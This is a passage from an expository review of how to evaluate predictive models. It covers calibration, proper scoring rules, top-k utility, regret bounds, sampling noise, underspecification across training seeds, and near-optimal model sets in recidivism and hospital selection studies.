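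Researchers do not usually follow this advice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, accuracy was the most common measure and appeared in over half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers. AUC was the most common at the third, which covers health. Fewer than 15% of the papers used a proper scoring rule. Accuracy is suitable only when each decision is made separately and false positives and false negatives do equal harm.

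### When calibration matters

Calibration matters whenever somebody uses the size of a score and not just its rank. The clearest case is a threshold set by costs. In the biopsy example, the right threshold was a 10% risk of cancer, but that is the right cut-off for a model's scores only if the model is calibrated. Suppose doctors apply it to the thousand people, with "qualified" now meaning that a patient has cancer:

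| Model | Excess loss (nats) | AUC | Utility with ten places | Mean regret at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true probabilities) | 0 | 0.608 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B (top groups swapped) | 0.009 | 0.608 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E (0.52, 0.51, 0.50) | 0.49 | 0.608 | 0.9 | 0.049 |
| F (base rate) | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.012 |

Model E puts everybody above the threshold, so 980 low-risk patients have needless biopsies. Model F puts everybody below it and misses the twenty high-risk patients, which does less harm in total. Model B makes no mistakes, because both of the groups it swapped are well above 10%, although the same swap was very harmful when places were scarce. Model E is therefore the worst model here, even though it was the best for filling ten places.

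Flores and colleagues found a real case in breast cancer screening data. Guidelines disagree about the risk at which preventive drugs are worthwhile, so the researchers averaged regret over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. They trained one boosted-tree model with an internal decision threshold of 2%. It did worse overall than a standard logistic model, with a log loss of 0.193 against 0.156 and an AUC of 0.591 against 0.606. But over the thresholds doctors would use, its average regret was about a fifth lower, at 0.0123 against 0.0153.

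If an agency's capacity increases from ten places to twenty, Model E still fills them correctly, but the agency can't use its scores to decide whether to fund more. The 11th to 20th places each have a 0.5 chance of going to a qualified person, while the 21st has only a 0.05 chance. Model E scores these people at 0.51 and 0.50, so the 21st place looks almost as worthwhile as the 11th. Its scores also add up to about 500 qualified people, when the true figure is about 63. Flores and colleagues note a related limit on top-k measures, which make sense only if more than k people would benefit from a place.

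Scores from different groups or sites must also be on the same scale if they go into a single list. Suppose the thousand people come from two hospitals, each with half of every risk group. The first hospital reports the true probabilities, and the second reports 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 instead of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. Both rank their own patients perfectly, but in the combined list all ten places go to the second hospital's patients, and expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.7. This is a realistic worry, since *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* warns that models which rank patients well can give poorly calibrated probabilities in new settings.

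Some people use the predicted risk itself, not just the ranking. A patient with a 5% risk who hears "50%" has been misinformed, however well the model ranks patients. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, advises that a model with a high AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit is not ready for clinical use. Net benefit is the value of the cases found minus the harm of needless treatment, at the threshold in use.

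How much calibration is enough depends on what one wants from it. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes four levels:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk matches the average observed risk.
- Weak calibration: predictions are also neither too extreme nor too cautious overall.
- Moderate calibration: among patients given any particular predicted risk, the observed rate equals it.
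- Strong calibration: the same holds for every combination of patient characteristics.

According to the review, moderate calibration guarantees non-harmful decisions. Model F is moderately calibrated, so the guarantee applies, but "non-harmful" means only that acting on the scores is no worse than ignoring them.

### Guarantees for many users at once

Theorists have tried to derive guarantees from calibration that hold for every user of a model, whatever their loss function. Perfect calibration provides two such guarantees, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls "no surprises" and "no regrets". A user who trusts the scores suffers the average loss they expected, and could not have done better by reinterpreting the scores. Real models are only approximately calibrated, so the question is how much a user can lose from a given calibration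 error.

The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between each score and the observed frequency among cases with that score. The ECE can overstate how much miscalibration harms a particular user. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest, when the true rates are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices.

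A good proper score does not make forecasts useful to every user either. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers an event that happens half the time and a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Suppose a user bets each round on whether the event will happen. A bet that it will happen gains 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong. A bet that it won't gains 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. Always betting that the event will happen earns an average of 0.4 per round, but following the forecasts earns only 0.3. This is because the forecaster is overconfident. When the forecast is 0, the event still happens 20% of the time, often enough to make betting on it worthwhile.

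The main guarantee in *U-Calibration* covers any sequence of yes-or-no events and any user whose utility lies between −1 and 1 on each event. If the user acts as though each forecast were the true probability, then:

total regret ≤ 4 × Σₚ |p·nₚ − mₚ|

Here nₚ is the number of times the forecast was p, and mₚ is the number of those times the event happened. The sum is the ECE multiplied by the number of events, so mean regret is at most four times the ECE. Regret in this theorem is the utility lost compared with acting on the base rate every time, which is a much weaker standard than making the best decision in each case.

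The U-calibration error is the largest total regret of any such user. Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method that keeps it to the order of √T over T events, even if an adversary chooses the events. No method can keep the total calibration error that low. But their method protects against the worst case over users, and *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that some users could still do better by running their own learning algorithm.

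Hu and Wu set a stricter standard, the calibration decision loss (CDL). It is the most that any user, with payoffs between 0 and 1, could gain if somebody replaced every score with the observed frequency for that score. They prove that:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

An ECE of 0.1 therefore means that the worst-off user loses between 0.01 and 0.2 per decision.

Nobody can estimate the CDL directly from a finite sample. If every prediction is different, each score occurs once, and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that a perfectly calibrated model can have a measured CDL of at least 1/9 however large the sample. They propose that users round the scores before acting on them, and they define a version of CDL computed on rounded scores. If this measure is at most α, a user who rounds each score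 to a grid of spacing about α and then trusts it loses at most 4α compared with the best possible reassignment of their actions. The error in estimating the measure shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, which is close to the best possible rate.

Gopalan and colleagues instead limit how users may reinterpret the scores. They prove that isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that never reverses the order of scores, does nearly as well for every proper loss as the best order-preserving correction. The restriction to order-preserving corrections matters when places are scarce. Applied to Model B, isotonic regression would give the two swapped groups the same score of 0.7. Expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, because places would be assigned at random among the top twenty, but it would not return to 0.9.

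An institution with k places cannot use any of these measures to establish that its model ranks well. Model F has no calibration error on any of them, yet it ranks poorly. The measures also concern users who decide each case separately. When places are limited, the reasoning behind the n/k bound shows that the loss of utility per place, compared with the best reordering of the model's own scores, is at most n/k times the ECE. Model D has an ECE of 0.004, which most developers would consider excellent. With ten places for a thousand people, the bound is 0.4, and Model D loses the full 0.4 per place.

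### Waiting for more accurate predictions

Collecting more data on each person normally makes a model's predicted probabilities more accurate. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that it can also make the ranking worse, because waiting for the data changes who is left to rank.

In their model, a planner wants to prevent failures such as evictions or students dropping out of school. Each person has a fixed probability p of failing in each period, and anyone who fails leaves the population. In every period, the planner sees whether each remaining person shows a warning sign, such as a missed rent payment. People with a higher p are more likely to show one. The planner ranks people by their number of warning signs, which is the best ranking in this model, and gives the available places to those at the top.

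Another period of observation gives the planner a better estimate of each remaining person's risk. But the people at highest risk, who were the easiest to identify, tend to fail first, and those who remain are harder to tell apart. Shirali and colleagues measure ranking risk as the chance that, of two remaining people, the one with the lower p has more warning signs. They find that it can improve in the next period only if:

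Var(p) / (1 − mean p)² − O(1/√t) < C/t

The left side is the harm from losing high-risk people, which grows with inequality (the variance of p). The right side is the gain from another observation, which shrinks as the number of periods t increases. C is a constant. The proof relies on approximations, so the condition indicates which factors matter but is not an exact test.

Suppose there are 10,000 people and six periods, the chance of a warning sign equals p, and a place prevents all later failures. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, people with a warning sign in the first period have an average p of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.24. People who are still there in the second period and have shown two signs have an average p of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The planner now knows more about each person, but the people at the top of the list are at lower risk than before,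 and there is one less period in which to protect them.

| Distribution of p | Places | Failures prevented by acting in period 1 | Failures prevented by acting in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 100 | 95 | 93 |
| Even from 0 to 1 | 500 | 476 | 464 |
| Mostly low, average 0.09 | 100 | 54 | 58 |
| Mostly low, average 0.09 | 500 | 271 | 231 |

Waiting helps only in the third row, where risks are less unequal and places are few. With 500 places, waiting does harm even in the less unequal population, because only about 117 people remain with two warning signs and most of the places go to people with one sign out of two, whose risk is lower. Shirali and colleagues derive the general condition for this set-up. If the density of p is proportional to (1 − p)^G, where a higher G means less inequality, then with six periods, waiting from the first to the second can help only if G is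 above 2.

For longer horizons, they prove that waiting beyond a time t* cannot increase utility. With T periods, N people and B places:

t* = T/2 + (G/4 + (γ + 1/γ)/4 + 1) × ((γ + 1) ln(N/B) + 1)

The parameter γ, which is above 1, describes how much more common warning signs are than failures. Shirali and colleagues' conclusion that planners rarely need to wait past the halfway point is true for long horizons, but the second term can be large. With places for 10% of people, maximum inequality (G = 0) and γ close to 1, it is about 8.4 periods, so the theorem rules nothing out unless the horizon is longer than about 17 periods. The theorem would therefore be uninformative for a school that collects data once a year.

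Shirali and colleagues also simulated a planner who can spread the places over several periods, using risks estimated from a long-running US study of students, about 7% of whom dropped out. A larger budget again favoured acting earlier. They assumed that each person's risk stays constant and that a place costs the same in every period. They do not recommend early or late action for any particular programme.

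## From validation data to new cases

The examples so far assumed the true probabilities were known. A developer has only a sample of past cases, and the people who will compete for places are not in it. Loss and utility measured on the sample can differ from their values for those people by chance, an error that shrinks as the sample grows. They can also differ because conditions change between the sample and deployment, and more data from the old conditions doesn't correct that.

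### Chance in finite samples

Suppose the losses on individual cases have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The average over n cases then has a standard error of 0.5/√n, or about 0.016 nats for 1,000 validation cases, which is larger than a tolerance of 0.01 nats. If two developers each test a model on their own 1,000 cases, the difference between their results has a standard error of about 0.022 nats. They would need about 19,200 cases each for a true difference of 0.01 nats to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and even then they would detect it only about half the time.

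Testing both models on the same cases helps a great deal. Some cases are hard for every model, such as a patient who looks healthy and then falls ill. These cases raise both losses together, so most of their effect cancels when the developer subtracts one loss from the other. If the case-by-case losses have a correlation of ρ, then:

standard error of the difference = 0.5 × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.98, the standard error for 1,000 cases falls from 0.022 to 0.003, and 384 cases are enough to reach the same threshold.

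Testing two models on the same cases helps less when they disagree about many individuals. For yes-or-no predictions, only the cases where the models disagree affect the difference in their error rates. The standard error of that difference is about √(d/n), where n is the number of cases and d is the share on which the models disagree. Marx and colleagues found a COMPAS model that was 1% less accurate than the best one and gave a different prediction for 17% of people. Establishing a difference in accuracy of that size with 95% confidence would take about 6,500 cases.

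### Picking the best of many models

Sheldon warned in a lecture that the best score among many models is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good models on the same 1,000 cases, again with a correlation of 0.98 between their losses. If the chance errors are roughly normal, the lowest measured loss will be about 0.0056 nats below the average of the hundred. With ten models, the gap is 0.0034 nats. Developers usually measure the loss tolerance from the lowest loss, so luck alone can account for more than half of a tolerance of 0.01.

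Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, estimated how much of the difference between training runs is luck of this kind. The runs had the same design but different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. After the full 64 epochs (passes through the data), the variance in test-set error between runs was about 20 times the variance in true error, the error over the whole population from which the test set came. The standard deviation of true error was only 0.033 percentage points. Networks trained for 4 epochs differed much more in true error, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points.

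A developer who keeps the best of many fully trained runs therefore gains almost nothing. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites another of Jordan's results, that a seed's performance on one test set had only a 3.1% correlation with its performance on a second.

Published comparisons often don't account for these errors. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues that 86% of medical image classification papers had more than a 5% probability of falsely claiming to outperform a rival method. That estimate left out variation between seeds, which the 2025 paper adds, and this raises the evidence needed for such a claim.

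### Why utility is noisier than loss

Utility depends on only the k selected people, so it varies more by chance than loss does. If 87% of the people a model selects are qualified on average, its measured utility with 100 places has a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13/100), or about 0.034. Two such models tested on independent samples would each need roughly 8,700 places for a utility difference of 0.01 to reach 1.96 standard errors. At a selection rate of 25%, that means nearly 35,000 candidates per model. The methods that Jain and colleagues compared in their hospital simulations differed by at most about 0.01, so a single hospital could not expect to detect the difference in its own records.

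Using the same candidates for both models helps here too, because the people whom both models select cancel out. If the models share 90 of every 100 selections, and 60% of the people selected by only one model are qualified, the standard error with 100 places falls from 0.048 to 0.022. About 1,840 places are then enough instead of 8,700, which is still a large number for most programmes. A developer can therefore often establish that two models have nearly equal loss long before anyone can establish the same for their utility.

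### Underspecification and structural conflict

Even an unlimited validation set covers only the conditions in which developers collected it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how equally good models behave when those conditions change. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equivalent performance on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. If those models behave differently elsewhere, arbitrary details of training determine how the chosen model behaves in deployment.

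The simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks almost everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β and D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, a D of 2 with a β of 0.7 fits the early counts as well as a D of 20 with a β of 0.25. In the standard epidemic model, however, infections peak at about 5% of the population when D is 2 and 48% when D is 20. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the forecast depends on which value of D the fitting algorithm happens to start from.

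A structural conflict is a different problem, in which a model lowers its training loss by learning the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicts cancer in the archived images, so a model needs it to reach the lowest possible held-out loss, but a new patient's lesion has no ink. All models trained well on these images would rely on the ink. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model that works in deployment may score as well as the others, but evaluators cannot identify it from the held-out score.

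Retraining helps tell the two problems apart. A structural conflict makes all retrained models worse in much the same way, while underspecification makes some of them worse than others.

### Retraining with only the seed changed

D'Amour and colleagues turned this into a protocol. They trained the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed, and checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores. They then ran stress tests, which measure performance on particular subgroups, on data from changed conditions, or on matched inputs that differ in one respect. Finally, they asked how much the stress-test results varied across models, whether the held-out score predicted this variation, and whether it exceeded what chance would produce.

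For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard network, on the ImageNet collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from the same pre-trained weights. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to the images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

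| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, uncorrupted | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted which copies would do well on corrupted images, and all the correlations were compatible with zero. Two ResNet-50 copies also gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. Accuracy varied more than chance would explain on ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet. The ImageNet result fits Jordan's later finding that fully trained copies hardly differ in true quality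 under the original conditions.

Still, the shared loss of accuracy was much larger than the differences between copies. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation across copies was 2.4 points. A developer who had somehow picked the best copy for pixelated images would still have had a model that performed poorly on them.

The medical studies used ten copies of each model. The first model detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more in AUC on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 of the test images came from the new camera, but the difference in variation was still significant after allowing for sample size (one-sided p = 0.007). Two copies with similar calibration on the four familiar cameras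 differed markedly on the new one. If a clinic applied the same risk threshold to both, it could refer quite different numbers of patients depending on which copy it used.

The evidence was weaker for the second medical model, which classifies skin conditions. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, but chance could easily explain this for three of the four types tested. The exception was type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale (p = 0.03), and one such result among four tests is not surprising. D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

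Their study of health records came closest to measuring decisions. The model predicts acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs. On the normalised area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking measure suited to rare events, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61. They suspected that the model relied partly on hospital routine, because sicker patients have extra blood tests at unusual hours. To test this, they shifted the recorded times and removed the blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

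Performance fell and became more varied. Two versions that differed only in their seed responded very differently, and the risk scores that crossed the decision threshold were mostly for different patients or times. Another version, trained without the time of day, performed just as well on the ordinary test set, so the model did not need that information to score well on held-out data. These results are good evidence of underspecification. But no hospital shifts the times in its patients' records by several hours, so the experiment does not show how much utility the model would lose in a real move to another hospital.

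Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so each model could use a different variant from the same cluster with little effect on accuracy in the mainly British population used for training. Among people outside that population, accuracy varied much more between models, and its rank correlation with accuracy in the British test set was only 0.135.

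### More recent studies of randomness in training

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a more extreme case in speech recognition. They fine-tuned a speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Every run began from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On held-out audiobooks, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the best model on audiobooks was the worst. Three runs of a model with a larger decoder showed the same pattern, with a range of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

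Ginjala and colleagues also separated chance in the test sample from differences between models. When they enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the sampling interval for their measure of inequality between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. In another collection, the error rates for Black speakers, the group the models served worst, spanned 4.68 points across the six seeds, 2.7 times the width of the 95% interval that a researcher with a single run would report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar ratio for fine-tuned language models, with variation between runs roughly twice the sampling error.

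Larger and more varied training data reduced the problem for speech but did not remove it. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with the effect of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. The seed had the larger effect on 23 of 30 measures of inequality between groups when the model was trained on 460 hours of data, but on only 6 when it was trained on 960 hours. More data of the same kind did not reliably help, since the effect of the seed grew between 100 and 460 hours. Training for three epochs instead of one did not help either.

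Properties that developers do not train for can vary far more across seeds than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that small changes to the input cannot change the prediction. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a range of 83 points. For comparison, the paper cites a study of 50 ResNet-50 models in which ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5 points.

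*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compared sources of randomness in training, using 100 networks for each. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced more disagreement than changing the data order or dropout, although fewer of the resulting networks were near-optimal. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. In the image experiments, near-optimal networks gave conflicting predictions for up to about 50% of cases in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and typically for less than 20% in the easier Fashion-MNIST. A case counts as conflicting if even one network's prediction differs from the others, so two networks chosen at random disagree much less often.

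Changing only the seed misses some of the disagreement, because the training sample is also random. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested this on artificial data in which half of the cases had labels that were effectively coin flips. Near-optimal models should split evenly on those cases. Decision trees trained on one fixed sample, with different seeds and settings, mostly agreed on them, which hid the uncertainty. When each tree was trained on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the original data, as few as 200 trees came close to an even split. Disagreement about such cases does not reduce expected utility, because they are all equally likely to be qualified.

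A small number of models can reveal most of the disagreement. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that 500 near-optimal decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people in the COMPAS data. An exhaustive search found over two million trees, but this raised the share only to 52%.

### Recidivism risk scores in Catalonia

A study of prisoners in Catalonia found less disagreement. Prisons there have used the risk assessment tool RisCanvi since 2009, and its scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, assembled records of about 17,500 releases from 2010 to 2019 and recorded whether each person returned to prison for a crime committed within five years of release.

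They then built simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for a prisoner's characteristics and compare the total with a cut-off. They found 78 systems within a tolerance of 0.01 on the training data, all with similar differences in error rates between demographic groups. The systems gave quite different weights to the same characteristics, but on the 1,881 people released in 2019, two systems chosen at random agreed in 91% of cases. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people.

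Singh and Castillo also proved that if a large set of models has an average error rate of L, two of them chosen at random must agree on at least about 1 − 2L(1 − L) of cases. Their basic scoring systems had an error rate of about 35% on the 2019 releases, which guarantees agreement on only 54% of cases. Actual agreement was much higher because the systems mostly made the same mistakes. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off. If these people's true risk is also close to the threshold for action, the choice between systems has little effect on expected utility.

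The contrast with COMPAS is smaller than it looks from the 91% agreement between pairs of systems, because about 30% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one system. The comparable COMPAS figures are 44% in the study by Marx and colleagues and 48% to 52% in the study by Frohnapfel and colleagues. Singh and Castillo also required every system to give more points for worse risk factors and to have similar error rates across groups, which they think may have reduced disagreement.

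Moving to new cases affected their systems in mostly the same way. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for people who reoffended and people who did not, fell from 75.8% on the training data to 70.0% on the 2019 releases. Its standard deviation on the new cases was only 0.6 points over ten runs of the basic system. The training data were also unrepresentative. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could include only people who had already reoffended, because they could not yet know who would stay out of prison for five years. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data.

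Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the near-optimal systems. On the 2019 releases, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 70.6%, almost the same as the basic system's 70.0%. But it wrongly classed 28% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with 43% for the basic system, and missed 31% of reoffenders, compared with 17%. Across the 1,881 people, that means about 200 fewer false alarms and 77 more missed reoffenders. The rule is therefore better only if missing a reoffender does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm.

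### When held-out performance predicts performance elsewhere

There is strong evidence that models with better held-out scores usually also perform better under new conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and an artificial task. Accuracy on the changed data rose with accuracy on the original data, often almost linearly. This relation held across model designs, training settings and amounts of training data. The correlation was weaker in some cases, including some artificial image corruptions and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images.

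This is compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality. Suppose accuracy under new conditions equals held-out accuracy minus a constant, plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between the two accuracies is then 0.995 across models whose held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.10 if that standard deviation is 0.1 points. Held-out performance is therefore a good reason to prefer a much better model to a much worse one, but a poor way to choose between members of a Rashomon set. That choice matters more when the random deviation is larger. The deviation was 0.2 points for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and 2.4 on pixelated images.

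Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) that validation on the original data cannot select models for new conditions without further assumptions. If every training photograph of a bird shows it in the countryside, a model that recognises birds and a model that recognises countryside can have the same loss on all data of that kind, but they will disagree about a bird in a city street. The original data does not determine which model is right, so a developer needs either examples from the new conditions or knowledge of what the labels mean. Held-out performance can therefore fail as a guide to new conditions, although the results of Miller and colleagues indicate that under many natural changes it does not fail badly.

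The bird example also suggests that held-out performance tends to be a poor guide to new cases when the training data contain a spurious correlation, a pattern such as the countryside background that predicts the label only in those data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that, with spurious correlations, the relation between accuracy on different subpopulations is curved instead of straight.

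Developers can partly check the relation without labels from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks agree with each other on the original data and on the changed data. Where accuracy followed a straight line closely, with an R² of at least 0.95, agreement followed almost the same line. Where the relation for accuracy was weak, so was the relation for agreement. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can plot it and see whether a line appears.

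This check is least reliable under spurious correlation, when several models can rely on the same misleading pattern and agree on wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* warns that agreement-based predictions would then systematically overestimate performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance on new data, found that current methods failed on subpopulations created by strong spurious correlations. On subpopulations without such correlations, the five methods it tested ranked performance fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

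A few hundred labelled cases from the new conditions can be more informative than a much larger validation set from the old ones. If two models disagree on 15% of new cases and differ in accuracy by 5 points, about 230 labelled cases bring the difference to 1.96 standard errors. A difference of 1 point would require nearly 5,800 cases, but choosing the worse model would then do less harm.

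## A test on hospital data: near-optimal models and a partial lottery

Jain and colleagues measured both loss and utility on hospital records that include each patient's later health. On average, near-optimal models were almost equally useful. The models also selected mostly the same patients for the available places, so many qualified patients had no chance of being selected by any of them. The researchers compared these models with a lottery among borderline patients.

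### The simulated care programme

The simulated hospital offers places in a care programme to patients who will soon be chronically ill. The real records are confidential, so the researchers who had found racial bias in the original selection system released a semi-synthetic version that closely mirrors them. Patients count as qualified if they will have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year. Each model predicts this from a patient's age, sex, illnesses and medical costs in the current year. If the minimum is one illness, 55% of patients are qualified, compared with 32% for two and 19% for three.

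Jain and colleagues split the records into training, validation and test sets in ten different ways. From each test set they drew 1,000 candidates 25 times, making 250 runs. There were places for 10%, 25% or 50% of the candidates, and top-k selection filled them. The researchers generated near-optimal models in four ways:

- Feature subsets: simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points, each using only a few of the patient's characteristics.
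- Bootstrapping: neural networks trained on different random samples of the training data.
- Shuffled data: a network that sees the training data in a new order in each epoch, with the predictions after each epoch counted as a separate model.
- Weight perturbation: a trained network whose weights the researchers deliberately push to raise the prediction for one validation patient or another, until the loss exceeds the tolerance.

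A model counted as near-optimal if its validation loss was within 0.01 nats of the best model made the same way.

### Almost equal utility

The table gives the average utility of each method's selections:

| Places | Qualified | Feature subsets | Bootstrapping | Shuffled data | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.877 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.602 | 0.604 | 0.605 | 0.604 |
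| 25% | 55% | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

Utility in the second row is low only because there are 500 places for about 320 qualified patients, which caps it at 0.64. Within each row, the four methods differ by at most 0.004. Across five more settings in the appendix, the largest gap is 0.012, when there are places for 10% of patients and 19% are qualified. The n/k bound allows utility to fall by up to 0.28 at a selection rate of 25%, but no gap near that size appeared on average.

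The small differences in utility did not favor the models with lower loss. With 32% of patients qualified, the scoring systems had slightly lower utility even though their average validation loss was the lowest, at 0.279 nats. The weight-perturbed networks had the highest loss, at 0.290 nats.

These figures are averages over hundreds of models and then over 250 runs, but a hospital uses one model on one group of patients. When there were places for 25% of patients and 32% were qualified, the standard deviation of utility between runs was about 0.02. Chance variation in the outcomes of 250 selected patients would alone produce about that much. But this standard deviation measures how much a method's average varied between groups of patients, not how much near-optimal models differed on the same group.

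The study's figures on disagreement put a rough limit on that second kind of variation. On average, two scoring systems chosen at random gave the same outcome to 95% of patients, so they disagreed about 50 of the 1,000 candidates and gave 25 of the 250 places to different people. If all 25 people selected by one system were qualified and all 25 selected by the other were not, utility would differ by 0.10. If 60% of both groups were qualified on average, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.014. A rare bad model among the 1,674 scoring systems could do worse than either figure suggests and would barely change the average.

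### The same patients miss out

At a utility of 0.877, about 219 of the 250 places go to qualified patients. Since about 320 patients are qualified, 101 of them (32%) miss out. Some of this is unavoidable, because even perfect predictions would leave out 70. If near-optimal models chose different people, however, a patient whom one model rejected might have a chance under another. Jain and colleagues counted the qualified patients whom no model of a given kind selected:

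| Method | Near-optimal models | Different selections | Qualified patients never selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature subsets | 1,674 | 502 | 10.3% |
| Bootstrapping | 997 | 997 | 16.3% |
| Shuffled data | 959 | 75 | 28.5% |
| Weight perturbation | 999 | 54 | 26.5% |

With shuffled data, going from one model to 959 reduced the share of qualified patients left out only from about 32% to 28.5%. Most of those models differed in their predictions but gave the places to the same patients. The scoring systems did much better on this measure, but it is generous because it counts a patient as having a chance even if only one of 1,674 models selects them.

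Across all nine settings, the share never selected ranged from 1% to 81%. The highest figure mostly reflects scarcity, since that setting had 100 places for about 550 qualified patients and any one selection had to leave out at least 82% of them.

### Equal selections that nobody can find in advance

Many other selections would have been just as good. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a, the number of selections with between k′ − Δ and k′ qualified people is:

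Σ C(n′, j) × C(n − n′, k − j), summed over j from k′ − Δ to k′

Here n′ is the number of qualified candidates. For the earlier example of ten candidates and five places, with k′ = 4 and Δ = 0, the formula gives the 60 selections already counted. It omits the six selections with five qualified people, although the definition of near-equal utility also includes anything better. For the hospital, where 219 of the 250 selected patients are qualified, the formula gives about 10¹³⁹ selections.

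If a hospital could draw one of these at random, every qualified patient would have a 68% chance of a place. If five hospitals with the same candidates each made an independent draw, all five would reject only 0.3% of qualified patients. Jain and colleagues conclude that near-optimal models recover only a narrow part of what is possible.

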